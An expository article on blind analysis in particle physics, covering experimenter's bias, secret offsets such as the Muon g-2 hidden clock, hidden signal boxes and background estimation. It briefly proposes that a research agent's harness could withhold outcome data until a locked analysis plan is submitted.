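# Blind analysis in physics and locked analysis plans for automated experiments

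## Why analysts hide results from themselves

In a blind analysis, researchers make every choice about how to treat their data before they can see the result. Until then, they may hide a number or the signal region, which is the part of the data where the effect under study would appear. Looking at the hidden result is called unblinding. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, trace the modern practice to an experiment of about 1990 and report that the number of blind experiments has grown steadily since.

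Medicine and psychology rely more on preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they know the outcome. Unlike blind analysis, preregistration hides nothing from the researchers, but it lets readers later compare the record with the published paper.

The same concern now applies to software that does research. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments or analyses with little human input. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and permissions and records what it does. A locked plan is an analysis plan that nobody can change after it is submitted. Because the harness controls which files the agent can open, it can withhold the outcome data until the agent has submitted a locked plan. Whether these precautions are worthwhile depends on what goes wrong when an honest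 analyst can see the results throughout the analysis.

### How an honest analyst gets a biased answer

*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) defines experimenter's bias as an unintended influence that pushes a measurement towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. The definition excludes fraud, which is intentional, and faults in the apparatus. Physicists can usually estimate the effect of such faults and add it to the error bar, but they have no way to calculate how much their own expectations changed a result. Klein and Roodman therefore conclude that the only remedy is a method that prevents the bias.

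Bias can enter a measurement through the choice of selection cuts. Most of the events a detector records are unwanted, so physicists keep only those that pass a series of thresholds, called cuts. Often a wide range of thresholds is defensible because the measurement's sensitivity barely changes across it. The numerical result still varies, because each threshold admits a slightly different sample of random events. An analyst who watches the result while adjusting a threshold may well find some settings more convincing than others, and can shift the answer by about as much as its statistical uncertainty.

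That sounds tolerable for one cut. Klein and Roodman show how it accumulates over several. Suppose $N$ background events lie in the region where a signal would appear. Each of $m$ cuts ought to keep a fraction $A_i$ of them, but the analyst has tuned it on this very dataset, so that it keeps a slightly larger fraction $A'_i$. The apparent significance of the non-existent signal, in standard deviations, is

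$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{A'_i}{A_i} - 1\right)\sqrt{N \prod_{i=1}^{m} A_i}$$

In Klein and Roodman's example, an analyst applies ten cuts to 2,500 events. Each cut should keep 90% of the events it receives, but tuning makes it keep an average of 1% more than it should. Ten untuned cuts would leave about 872 events, and the tuned cuts leave 10.5% more, an excess of about 91. The ordinary random fluctuation in a count of 872 is about 30, so the bias alone produces a three-sigma signal. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that a 1% bias on every cut is hard to reach, because the random variation in what a single cut accepts is smaller than that.

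Oser's physics colloquium *Blind Analyses* (2010) gave a more realistic figure. His invented graduate student, Igor, has the same 2,500 events and ten cuts. Simulations show that the best threshold is about 0.90 but cannot distinguish 0.88 from 0.92, so for each cut Igor picks whichever value in that range gives the strongest signal in his data. A referee would not have questioned any of these choices. On 1,000 simulated datasets containing only background, this procedure raised the average significance from zero to 1.1 sigma and the frequency of false three-sigma discoveries from 0.2% to 4.5%.

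Searches for rare processes leave even more room for bias, because the analyst can inspect events one at a time, and close inspection will turn up something odd about nearly every event. Analysts can also find reasons to reject whole batches of data. In the 1960s a group reported that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 meson was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. Oser recounts that the experimenters had been throwing out runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complicated that they could always find some reason to distrust a run.

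Bias can also enter when analysts decide when to stop looking for mistakes, which any complicated analysis is likely to contain. Oser describes an analyst who gets a strange result, spends a couple of days checking, finds a bug in the code, fixes it, and now agrees with the prediction. Each step is good practice, but the analyst might never have found the bug if the first result had agreed with the prediction. Mistakes that push a result towards the expected value are therefore more likely to survive than those that push it away. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field.

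Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, in which Nichols and Hull reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later physicists reworked the data and found a wrong physical constant, logarithms taken to the wrong base and several unit errors. Correcting these mistakes increased the disagreement to 10%. Jeng guesses that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the errors had moved their result away from the theory's prediction instead of towards it.

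In 1915, Einstein and de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its angular momentum. They expected a value of 1 and reported 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

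### Choosing among analyses after seeing them

The remaining route is to run several reasonable analyses and report the one that worked. Here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose there is no real effect, and each analysis has a probability $\alpha$ of announcing one anyway. A single analysis correctly finds nothing with probability $1-\alpha$, and $k$ independent analyses all find nothing with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

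$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

At the conventional $\alpha = 0.05$ this comes to about 23% for five analyses and 64% for twenty.

Real analyses of one dataset are not independent because they share the same observations, so a fluke that produces a false positive in one tends to produce one in the others. The true chance of a false positive is therefore lower than the formula gives. It lies somewhere between the formula's figure and 5%, the chance if all twenty analyses were identical. Igor's tuning shows how much the correlation matters. He scanned a range of settings for each of ten cuts, which gave him far more than 23 combinations, yet his false-alarm rate rose only to what about 23 independent attempts at 0.2% each would have produced. That was still more than twenty times his original rate.

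Competent analysts can reach different results from the same data. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, gave 29 research teams the same records from four football leagues and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but individual estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very large effect. The teams then criticised one another's methods at length and judged some weaker than others, but never agreed on a best one. The study shows how much choice even a competent analyst has when working alone. It does not measure bias, because no team was choosing from the full list of 29 answers.

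The error rate $\alpha$ is correct only if the researcher chose the test without regard to its outcome. This is why researchers distinguish confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for claims in the data. Exploring is fine, but it is a mistake to report a claim found that way with the error rate of a confirmatory test.

### Has it actually happened?

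Physicists have long suspected that earlier results influence new ones. The Particle Data Group, which compiles the accepted values of particle properties, wrote in 1980, in a passage that Jeng quotes, that there is a germ of truth in the old joke about the experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer agrees with previous experiments, and then publishes.

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of experimenters favoring an expected result. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 differed by about 17 km/s from the value that far more precise work later established. They used different techniques, so a single shared fault is a less likely explanation. In a 1957 post-mortem, the physicist R. T. Birge suggested that an investigator hunts for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

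The Particle Data Group's plots of its own values over time, most recently in *History plots* (2024), offer more modern but limited evidence. Each published average includes many of the measurements used in the previous one, so successive values are bound to resemble each other. Klein and Roodman therefore examined the individual measurements of four quantities: the lifetime of the neutron, the lifetime of the short-lived neutral kaon, the mass of the Λ particle, and a ratio of two constants that govern neutron decay. For each measurement, they checked whether it was closer to the average in print at the time or to the value accepted in 2004.

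They used χ², which divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by that measurement's error bar, squares the results and adds them up. If the error bars are right and the reference value is true, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. χ² was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom when the earlier averages were the reference values, and 249.7 for about 82 when the final values were used instead.

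Both fits are poor, so the error bars were too small whichever reference we use. Because an earlier average has its own error, independent new measurements should generally land closer to the true value than to that average. These measurements landed closer to the earlier average, which means they were not independent of the earlier results.

The cause need not have been psychological. Klein and Roodman point out that experimenters who share a technique also share its undiscovered faults, and that a physical correction nobody knew about for decades would have shifted all the early values together. They also call their own set of measurements "selected (and hence biased!)". In a much larger survey, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results agree better when they were published close together, a pattern absent from his medical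 data. He attributes this to expectations or to common methods, but the data do not show which.

Roodman's other exhibit has the opposite look: the measurements agree too well with one another. He collected 14 measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of charged and neutral B mesons, particles that contain a bottom quark. Their average was 1.073 ± 0.014, with a χ² of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, where one would expect something near 13. The probability of a value that small or smaller follows from the χ² distribution:

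$$P(\chi^2_{13} \le 4.5) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(6.5)}\int_0^{2.25} t^{5.5}e^{-t}\,dt \approx 0.015$$

That is about one chance in 65. If the error bars were honest, fourteen experiments should have disagreed more than these did.

Roodman's position is roughly that the agreement is suspiciously close, but he draws no negative conclusion about any individual result. There are good reasons for this restraint. Particle physicists publish averages for hundreds of quantities, so anyone who looks through them is bound to find a one-in-65 oddity. Cautious experimenters who overstate their systematic errors would produce the same small χ² without any bias. The average has also held up well, so if the early experimenters were biased towards a common value, that value was roughly right. *Averages of b-hadron, c-hadron, and τ-lepton properties as of 2023* (2024) puts the ratio at 1.076 ± 0.004, using several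 of the same old measurements along with much more precise new ones.

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, so overcautious error bars would be unusual. Jeng points out the one exception in the study, a comparison between two versions of the ohm, where everyone knew that the ratio should be exactly one. Those results clustered so tightly around one that chance would produce such close agreement only once in 200 times.

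All of this evidence is circumstantial, because it infers what analysts were thinking from the pattern of their results. The closest thing to a direct test came from a group led by Fairbank, which had measured charges of almost exactly one third of an electron's charge on small niobium spheres, an apparent sign of free quarks. Critics were suspicious of the group's complicated corrections, so the group added an unknown random offset to its data and removed it only after finishing every calculation. The charges then came out at 0.189 and 0.253 of an electron's charge, which fits no major theory. These are only two values, but the thirds disappeared when the analysts could not see what result they were getting as they worked.

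### Dunnington's angle

The remedy is older than most of this evidence. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington set out to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which earlier experimenters had published widely differing values. His formula included the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and not to tell him its value. Dunnington could then take data, look for errors and work out corrections without being able to compute the true result. When he had finished, he measured the angle, put it into the formula and published the result.

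He explained why in the paper: "It is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value." One can do so, he added, by seeking out the corrections that move the result toward that value. The arrangement hid only one number and left everything else open to inspection.

### Removing the information or recording the intention

Blinding and preregistration address the same problem. Blinding hides the information that would steer the analyst's choices, while preregistration leaves that information visible but records the analyst's plan beforehand. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post on blinding in experimental psychology, describes both methods as ways to stop researchers from chasing significant results and from seeing what they expected to see.

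Registered plans and blinding protect against somewhat different things. A registered plan narrows the choice among analyses, if people follow it. It does much less to prevent stopping bias, since few plans specify how long to keep looking for bugs, and the researcher can see the result while deciding. Blinding addresses stopping bias directly by hiding the result. But a team that blinds its data without writing down a plan can still unblind four results and publish only one.

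As the same post points out, blinding also requires a data manager who hides the outcome and a separate analyst who works without it. Dunnington's machinist filled the first role. A research agent makes many analytic choices of its own, and it already reads every file through a harness. The harness can therefore act as the data manager and also keep the dated copy of the plan.

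## Hiding a number behind a secret offset

Dunnington kept his answer from himself by leaving one angle unmeasured. Few modern experiments can copy him directly, because physicists have to calibrate their detectors long before they finish the analysis. They can get much the same protection from software that adds a secret number, the hidden offset, to the result before anyone sees it. If $x$ is the true result, the analysts see

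$$x_{\text{hidden}} = s\,x + C$$

where $C$ is a constant that the program picks at random and $s$ is a secret sign, either +1 or −1. Some experiments leave out the sign. At unblinding the analysts learn $C$ and $s$ and solve for $x$. Adding a constant changes neither the error bar nor how well a model fits the data, so most of the usual checks still work while the offset is in place.

### KTeV's fit

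According to Klein and Roodman, the first experiment to use a hidden offset was KTeV, which measured a quantity called ε′/ε. It describes a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of neutral kaons. These particles come in a long-lived form, $K_L$, and a short-lived one, $K_S$, and both can decay into two neutral pions or two charged ones. For each kind of pion pair, KTeV divided the decay rate of $K_L$ by that of $K_S$. If the result is $R_0$ for neutral pions and $R_{\pm}$ for charged ones, dividing the first by the second gives the double ratio, which depends on ε′/ε:

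$$\frac{R_0}{R_{\pm}} \approx 1 - 6\,\mathrm{Re}(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)$$

The measurement was vulnerable to bias. Two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 standard deviations, and theoretical estimates ranged from a few times $10^{-4}$ to perhaps $15 \times 10^{-4}$. KTeV also had to use a simulation to correct its ratio of long-lived to short-lived decays by roughly 10%, and needed to understand that correction to about 0.1%. By the formula above, an error of 0.1% in the double ratio shifts ε′/ε by about $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, as large as the total uncertainty KTeV was aiming for. A physicist who could see the result while refining the simulation could have shifted that result substantially without meaning to.

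KTeV's fitting program therefore reported only the hidden value. It drew $C$ from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about $60 \times 10^{-4}$, and it chose the sign at random. The random sign concealed the direction of every change, so if a new selection cut raised the hidden value, the true value might have gone up or down. KTeV had to remove the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors fully, but it kept the constant until a week before it announced the result, which it later revised. The physicists had to give up only one comparison, the double ratio itself. They lost little by this, because they analysed the charged and neutral decays almost separately.

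### One offset or two

Suppose two teams analyse the same data, and their true results, which neither team knows, are 20 and 23 in units of $10^{-4}$. What they can learn from each other depends on whether they share an offset.

| | Team A sees | Team B sees | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| Both use C = +47 | 67 | 70 | 3 |
| A uses +47, B uses −31 | 67 | −8 | −75 |
| Both use C = +47 and s = −1 | 27 | 24 | −3 |

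If two teams add the same secret constant to their results, it cancels when they subtract one result from the other. They can see that they disagree by 3, for example, and look for the reason without knowing whether the answer is near 20 or near 200. If the teams use separate constants, the difference between their results is meaningless because it mostly comes from the constants. Multiplying both results by the same secret sign hides which team's result is higher but not the size of the disagreement.

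Separate offsets are useful because they prevent teams from comparing results. A team that can see its rival's result may keep looking for mistakes until the two agree, which is the same stopping bias that arises when a team compares its result with the textbook value. Klein and Roodman recommend that competing teams start with separate offsets and switch to a common one when they are ready to compare.

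### A clock set wrong on purpose

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used both kinds of offset and hid another offset in the apparatus. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength physicists express as a number called $g$. In the simplest theory, $g$ is exactly 2. Short-lived "virtual" particles around the muon raise it slightly, and the fractional excess, $a_\mu = (g-2)/2$, is about 0.00117. Undiscovered particles would also contribute, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of new physics. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found such a gap, and Fermilab built its experiment to test that result.

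The experiment stores muons in a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. As a muon circulates, the direction of its spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The rate at which the spin pulls ahead, $\omega_a$, corresponds to about 229,000 turns per second. Muons decay into positrons, and the most energetic positrons appear when spin and travel line up, so the 24 detectors around the ring record a count that rises and falls at this frequency. Magnetic probes measure the field through a second frequency, $\tilde\omega'_p$, at which protons in water would precess in the same field. The answer follows from the ratio of the two and some constants known from other experiments:

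$$a_\mu = \frac{\omega_a}{\tilde\omega'_p}\cdot\frac{\mu'_p}{\mu_B}\cdot\frac{m_\mu}{m_e}$$

Here $\mu'_p/\mu_B$ compares the proton's magnetism with a standard unit, and $m_\mu/m_e$ is the muon's mass divided by the electron's. A change of one part per million (ppm) in $\omega_a$ changes $a_\mu$ by 1 ppm.

The detectors use a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the clock's real frequency was a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. A slow clock ticks fewer times during each turn of the spin, so analysts who assume 40 MHz think the turn took less time than it did and get a frequency that is too high by 25 to 75 ppm. This multiplies the result by an unknown factor, but for such small changes the effect is the same as adding an unknown $C$.

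*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that one master clock drives both the precession and the field measurements, but the secret shift applies only to the signal used for precession. If the shift had slowed both signals by the same fraction, the two errors would have cancelled in the ratio and everyone would have seen the true answer.

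People outside the collaboration set the clock and watched over it. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) names them as Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, with Rick Ford joining them for the last round of data. To check that the clock was not drifting, the experimenters compared it with a second, independently stabilised clock that was also secret. The comparison would reveal any drift without revealing the frequency.

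A group at Irvine had done something similar on a smaller scale in 1985, when it tested Newton's law of gravity to about one part in 10,000 while knowing one of its test masses only to 1%. Someone outside the group knew the exact mass. Klein and Roodman doubted that a single detector parameter could hide the answer in most modern experiments, but the g-2 clock did so for six years of data.

### The software offsets and their removal

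The clock could not stop the analysis teams from drifting towards one another, because they all worked with data timed by the same clock. Each team therefore had its own software offset as well. The collaboration gave the recipe in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021). A team chose a phrase, and a standard program turned it into seeds for a random number generator, which drew an offset from a flat range of ±24 ppm with slightly blurred edges. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a team could compare this month's fit with last month's. The fits expressed the precession frequency before corrections, $f$, as a distance in parts per million from a reference frequency $f_0$ of 229,100 turns per second:

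$$f = f_0\left(1 + \frac{R + \Delta}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the team's secret offset. The teams could see $R$ but not $\Delta$. The physicists measuring the magnetic field had software offsets too. The review *Muon g-2* reports that the Brookhaven collaboration had taken special care to hide the precession offsets from the people analysing the field. Anyone who knew one frequency could have steered the ratio by adjusting the other.

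The collaboration removed these layers in a fixed order. First each team finished its analysis, including cross-checks and an estimate of systematic errors, and other members reviewed it. Then all the teams switched to a common software offset, a step they called relative unblinding. In the final round, teams also fitted data that other teams had reconstructed, and changed their methods step by step to find the source of any difference. According to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025), the comparison led to minor fixes in two of the seven analyses that went into the average. In one, the team had left a reference frequency free to vary when it should have been fixed. The fixes changed results by only a few parts per billion (ppb), and the teams made them without knowing whether they moved the results towards or away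 from the theoretical prediction.

The outsiders revealed the clock frequency only after this. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the collaboration first had to agree unanimously that the analysis was mature. For the first dataset, the collaboration kept both the common software offset and the clock frequency secret until it had made its final decision to publish, so it committed to the result before learning whether the result agreed with Brookhaven's.

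### The results, and a prediction that moved

The first result, from data taken in 2018, had a precision of 0.46 ppm. It agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. Averaging it with the earlier measurements widened the gap to 4.2 standard deviations. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023) added the 2019 and 2020 data. The last result, announced in 2025, used all the data up to 2023 and reached 0.127 ppm, better than the design goal of 0.14 ppm.

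| | Value of $a_\mu$, in units of $10^{-11}$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 0.37 ppm |
| Fermilab, 2018 data, as published in 2021 | 116,592,040 ± 54 | 0.46 ppm |
| Fermilab, 2019–2020 data, with later corrections | 116,592,070 ± 25 | 0.21 ppm |
| Fermilab, all data, 2025 | 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8 | 0.127 ppm |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.53 ppm |

Between 2021 and 2025 the measurement rose by about 30 units, well inside its first error bar. The prediction rose by 223 units, more than five times its stated 2020 uncertainty. The final measurement differs from the old prediction by between five and six standard deviations, which particle physicists would normally call a discovery, but it does not differ significantly from the new prediction.

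Almost all of the change came from the effect of virtual particles that feel the strong nuclear force. Theorists can derive this effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, or calculate it from first principles on supercomputers, a method called lattice QCD. In 2020 the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, the international group that publishes the recommended prediction, used the collision data. A newer collision experiment, CMD-3, then disagreed with the older ones. By then several groups had calculated the effect with lattice QCD, and the 2025 prediction uses only their results for it because the collision data were too scattered to average. Aguillard and colleagues caution in their final report that physicists still have to resolve the conflict between the two methods before the comparison with theory is firm.

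Fermilab's secret clock stopped the people measuring $a_\mu$ from steering towards a prediction, but it didn't protect the prediction itself, because theorists could read the Brookhaven and Fermilab values in the journals. This doesn't mean the theorists were biased, and the scatter in the collision data was a good reason to change method. For the same protection, though, theorists need secret offsets on their own calculations. Anyone weighing a claim that theory and experiment agree or disagree should ask whether both were blinded.

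### Where an offset stops working

The range of possible offsets has to be wider than the differences that would tempt an analyst. In 2021 the gap between Fermilab's result and the prediction was about 2 parts per million (ppm). If the offset could be no larger than 1 ppm, an analyst who saw a hidden result 2 ppm above the prediction would know that the true result was above it too. The actual offsets ranged over tens of ppm, so the true result could have been above or below the prediction. Klein and Roodman suggest drawing the offset from a smooth distribution wide enough to cover all earlier measurements and predictions, as KTeV's was.

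Even a large offset hides only the result's value, so without a secret sign, analysts can still see whether each choice raises or lowers the result. The Muon g-2 formula has no secret sign, and everyone knew that a larger $a_\mu$ would mean a more exciting paper. A team that wanted a larger value could in principle have favoured the choices that raised it. The later comparison between teams makes this harder, since all the teams would have had to raise their results by about the same amount.

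Analysts must also be unable to work out the offset from anything else they can see. A g-2 team could have recovered its own software offset by running its phrase through the program, so this layer of blinding depended on the team's restraint. The clock layer didn't depend on restraint because no file held the correct times.

Ordinary plots can also reveal the answer. The BABAR experiment measured a difference between the decays of B mesons and their antiparticles, and it hid the fitted number with an offset. But the physicists also needed to plot when the decays happened, and anyone who saw the two kinds plotted separately could estimate the difference. BABAR first solved this by flipping one of the two distributions and shifting both by a secret amount of time. It also banned drawing the fitted curve over the data, because the curve would have revealed what the scatter in the points hid.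 By its third public result, it had switched to the simpler method of plotting only the sum of the two distributions. Cosmologists have so many revealing plots that some alter the whole galaxy catalogue instead.

None of this catches mistakes that every team shares. While preparing the 2025 result, the g-2 collaboration found three problems in its published work. The detectors' response dropped slightly after each hit, in time with the precession. Leftover fields from the magnets that kick muons into orbit varied across the beam more than the physicists had allowed for. Part of one correction had the wrong sign. All three errors happened to shift the results in the same direction. Correcting them raised the first result by 50 ppb and the 2019–2020 result by 98 ppb, nearly half of the latter's error bar.

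Those results had been through every layer of blinding, and comparing the teams' analyses had not exposed the problems. The sagging response affected both of the main ways of reconstructing positrons, and the other two faults were in corrections applied after the collaboration averaged the teams' frequencies. Blinding did help with the repair, because the collaboration settled all three corrections before it unblinded the new data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old results match the new one.

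An offset suits an experiment whose answer is a single number that the analysts can keep separate from the data. In a search for a rare decay, the answer is often the number of events left after the cuts, so an offset can't hide it from anyone who can see and count those events.

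## Closing off the signal region and working with the rest of the data

When an experiment's result is a count of events, physicists define the signal region in advance, remove every event in it from their working files, and restore those events only after fixing every choice that could change the count. This region is called a hidden signal box.

The earliest use that Roodman knew of was in a search for $K_L \to \mu e$, the decay of a long-lived neutral kaon into only a muon and an electron. Nobody expected this decay under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The experiment was sensitive to about one such decay in $10^{11}$ kaon decays. At that level physicists expect a handful of candidates at most, so accepting or rejecting a single event can decide what they announce.

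### Drawing the box

A later experiment at Brookhaven, E871, repeated the search with data from 1995 and 1996. Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues describe in *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation from K⁰_L→μ±e∓ Decay* how they located each candidate by two numbers. The first was the mass of the parent particle, calculated as if it had decayed into only the muon and electron. For a real signal this is the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV/c². The second, $p_T^2$, was the square of the pair's sideways momentum relative to the kaon's path. For a real signal it is close to zero, because no unseen particle has carried momentum away.

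The box covered masses from 490 to 505 MeV/c², about five times the measurement error on each side of the kaon's mass, and $p_T^2$ below 100 (MeV/c)². The final signal region was much smaller, roughly 495 to 502 MeV/c² with $p_T^2$ below 20 (MeV/c)². The physicists set its boundary while the box was still closed, which is why Roodman recommends making the box somewhat larger than the final region. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, adds that measurement error shifts some real signal events outwards, where a tight box would leave them visible. But a very large box also hides the nearby data that best describe the background.

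In practice, the box is a filter. Harrison describes a cut that temporarily removes the hidden events from the dataset before any later step, so they appear in no file or plot the analysts use. Someone who can apply a filter can usually remove it, so this form of blinding depends on the analysts' restraint, much as the g-2 teams' software offsets did.

E871's main background came from kaons that decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino. The detector does not detect the neutrino, and the pion can decay into a muon in flight. A correctly measured event of this kind has a mass of at most 489.3 MeV/c², just below the box, but an electron that scatters off material near the front of the detector can make the mass look higher. The physicists studied these events outside the box, at high mass and at $p_T^2$ between 100 and 900, and compared them with a simulation. They then added requirements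 on how the two particles shared their momentum, and set all the cuts together to reduce this expected background from about one event to 0.1. Another tenfold reduction would have removed half of any real signal.

When they opened the box, the signal region was empty. If the expected number of signal events is $\mu$, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$, which falls to 10% at $\mu = 2.3$. The experiment therefore excluded, at 90% confidence, any decay rate that would have produced more than 2.3 events on average, which limits the decay to fewer than about one kaon in 200 billion. The rest of the box held about as many events as the simulation predicted, according to *Quark Mixing Matrix Studies and Lepton Flavor Violation Searches Using Rare Decays*.

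### What has to be ready before the box is opened

Analysts must fix more than the cuts before unblinding. Harrison reports that analysts on the BABAR experiment first presented the expected number of background events in the box, the fraction of real signal that would survive the cuts, the expected sensitivity and the systematic errors. Once they had permission to unblind, they only had to count the events in the box. For important results, the collaboration sometimes held an "unblinding party" around a public terminal, where someone ran the last piece of code.

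The background prediction has to come first because the count is judged against it. The NA62 experiment at CERN searched for several forbidden decays, and *Search for lepton number and flavour violation in K⁺ and π⁰ decays* (2021) gives the predictions beside the counts. For one decay, the physicists predicted 0.92 ± 0.34 background events and found two. With no signal, a mean of 0.92 gives two or more events about 23% of the time, so they reported no discovery and set a limit. An analyst who had seen those two events earlier might have found a reason to reject them, and would then have published a stronger limit than the data supported.

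### Estimating the background from three neighbours

Analysts learn about the inside of a box mostly from control regions, parts of the data chosen to contain almost no signal. A control region next to the signal region in the measured variable is called a sideband. If the background changes smoothly with mass, for example, physicists can fit a curve to the events on both sides of the box and use it to estimate the number of background events inside.

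Analysts who tune their cuts on a sideband can mislead themselves, as Igor did, and then underestimate the background. Harrison proposes tuning the cuts on simulated events and half of the sideband, then using the other half to measure how much background the cuts let through.

When no single smooth curve describes the background, physicists often use two cuts and count the events in the four resulting regions. Suppose the counts are as follows.

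| | Passes cut 2 | Fails cut 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes cut 1 | A: hidden | B: 40 |
| Fails cut 1 | C: 60 | D: 300 |

Among events that fail cut 1, there are 60 that pass cut 2 for every 300 that fail it, a ratio of 0.2. If the same ratio holds for events that pass cut 1, the 40 events in B imply 8 in A:

$$N_A = \frac{N_B N_C}{N_D} = \frac{40 \times 60}{300} = 8.0$$

The three counts are random, and each has a relative variance of one over the count. For a product and quotient of independent counts these add, so the uncertainty is

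$$8.0 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{300}} = 8.0 \times 0.212 = 1.7$$

The prediction is therefore 8.0 ± 1.7. The actual background count in A will also fluctuate around its mean by about $\sqrt{8} = 2.8$.

This estimate assumes that the two cuts are independent for background events. If a fraction $p$ of $N$ background events passes cut 1 and a fraction $q$ passes cut 2, independence means that $Npq$ events pass both. Regions B, C and D then hold $Np(1-q)$, $N(1-p)q$ and $N(1-p)(1-q)$ events, so $N_BN_C/N_D$ equals $Npq$. But if background events that pass cut 1 are more likely to pass cut 2, the ratio of events that pass cut 2 to events that fail it might be 0.3 for them instead of 0.2. Region A would then hold 12 background events, and the four extra events would look like a signal. The ±1.7 does not cover this error, because it includes only the random scatter in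 the counts.

The formula also assumes that only region A contains signal, as *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* (2024) explains. Signal events that leak into B or C raise the background estimate and hide part of the signal. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), from the CMS detector collaboration at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, notes that a statistical fit can allow for this leakage, but that the search still becomes less sensitive.

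### Testing the estimate without opening the box

A validation region is a part of the data with little signal where analysts can compare a prediction with a count. In the example, they could divide the events that fail cut 2 into those that fail narrowly and those that fail clearly. Suppose region B has 15 narrow failures and 25 clear ones, while D has 100 and 200. The same formula predicts 25 × 100 / 200 = 12.5 narrow failures in B, which the analysts can compare with the actual 15. The difference of 2.5 is smaller than its uncertainty of about 4.6, so the prediction passes the test. The test is weak, however, because with counts this small a correlation that changed the count by a third could easily have gone unnoticed.

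Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider lay out their regions to allow such tests. In one search, the ATLAS collaboration, which runs another large detector there, left gaps between the control and signal regions. *Search for pairs of muons with small displacements in pp collisions* (2023) explains that the gaps reduced signal contamination and made room for validation regions. CMS also uses validation regions between the control and signal regions to measure small correlations, according to *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024). In another ATLAS search, *Search for neutral long-lived particles in pp collisions* (2022), the four-region method's estimates agreed with the counts to within one standard deviation in every validation region. Those tests were statistically more precise than the final count in region A. But a validation region can only test independence near the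 signal region, so analysts have to assume that the result also holds inside it.

### Rehearsing with artificial and partial data

Simulation supplies the signal events that the real data may not contain, so analysts use it to work out how much signal their cuts will keep. To find out how sensitive the whole analysis will be, they can use Asimov data, an artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value. In the example, the Asimov count in region A is 8 without a signal, and 18 if a theory predicts ten signal events. If the analysts knew the background exactly, the standard formula for the expected significance with $s$ signal and $b$ background events would give

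$$Z = \sqrt{2\left[(s+b)\ln\left(1+\frac{s}{b}\right)-s\right]} = 3.0$$

for $s = 10$ and $b = 8$. Including the ±1.7 lowers this to about 2.5. The analysts thus learn that larger control regions would help, and they learn it without looking at region A. Asimov data cannot reveal a missing background, though, because the analysts build them from the backgrounds they already know about.

In a signal injection test, analysts add fake signal events to see whether their method recovers them. Suppose they add ten to region A and, to represent leakage, five to region B. The background estimate rises from 8 to 45 × 60 / 300 = 9. Region A now holds 18 events, so the estimated signal is nine events instead of ten. The analysts can correct for this loss before they unblind the signal region.

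Analysts can also look at a small random fraction of the real data, including the part inside the box. Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, gives about 25% as a typical fraction but knows of no good rule for choosing it. If the fraction is too small, it will miss rare backgrounds. A background that contributes four events to the full dataset leaves none in a random quarter about a third of the time. Roodman warns that if the fraction is too large, there is little point in hiding the rest. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) holds that analysts who tune their methods on such a sample must leave it out of the final result if they want to call the analysis fully blind, which reduces statistical precision somewhat.

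### The Higgs search of 2012

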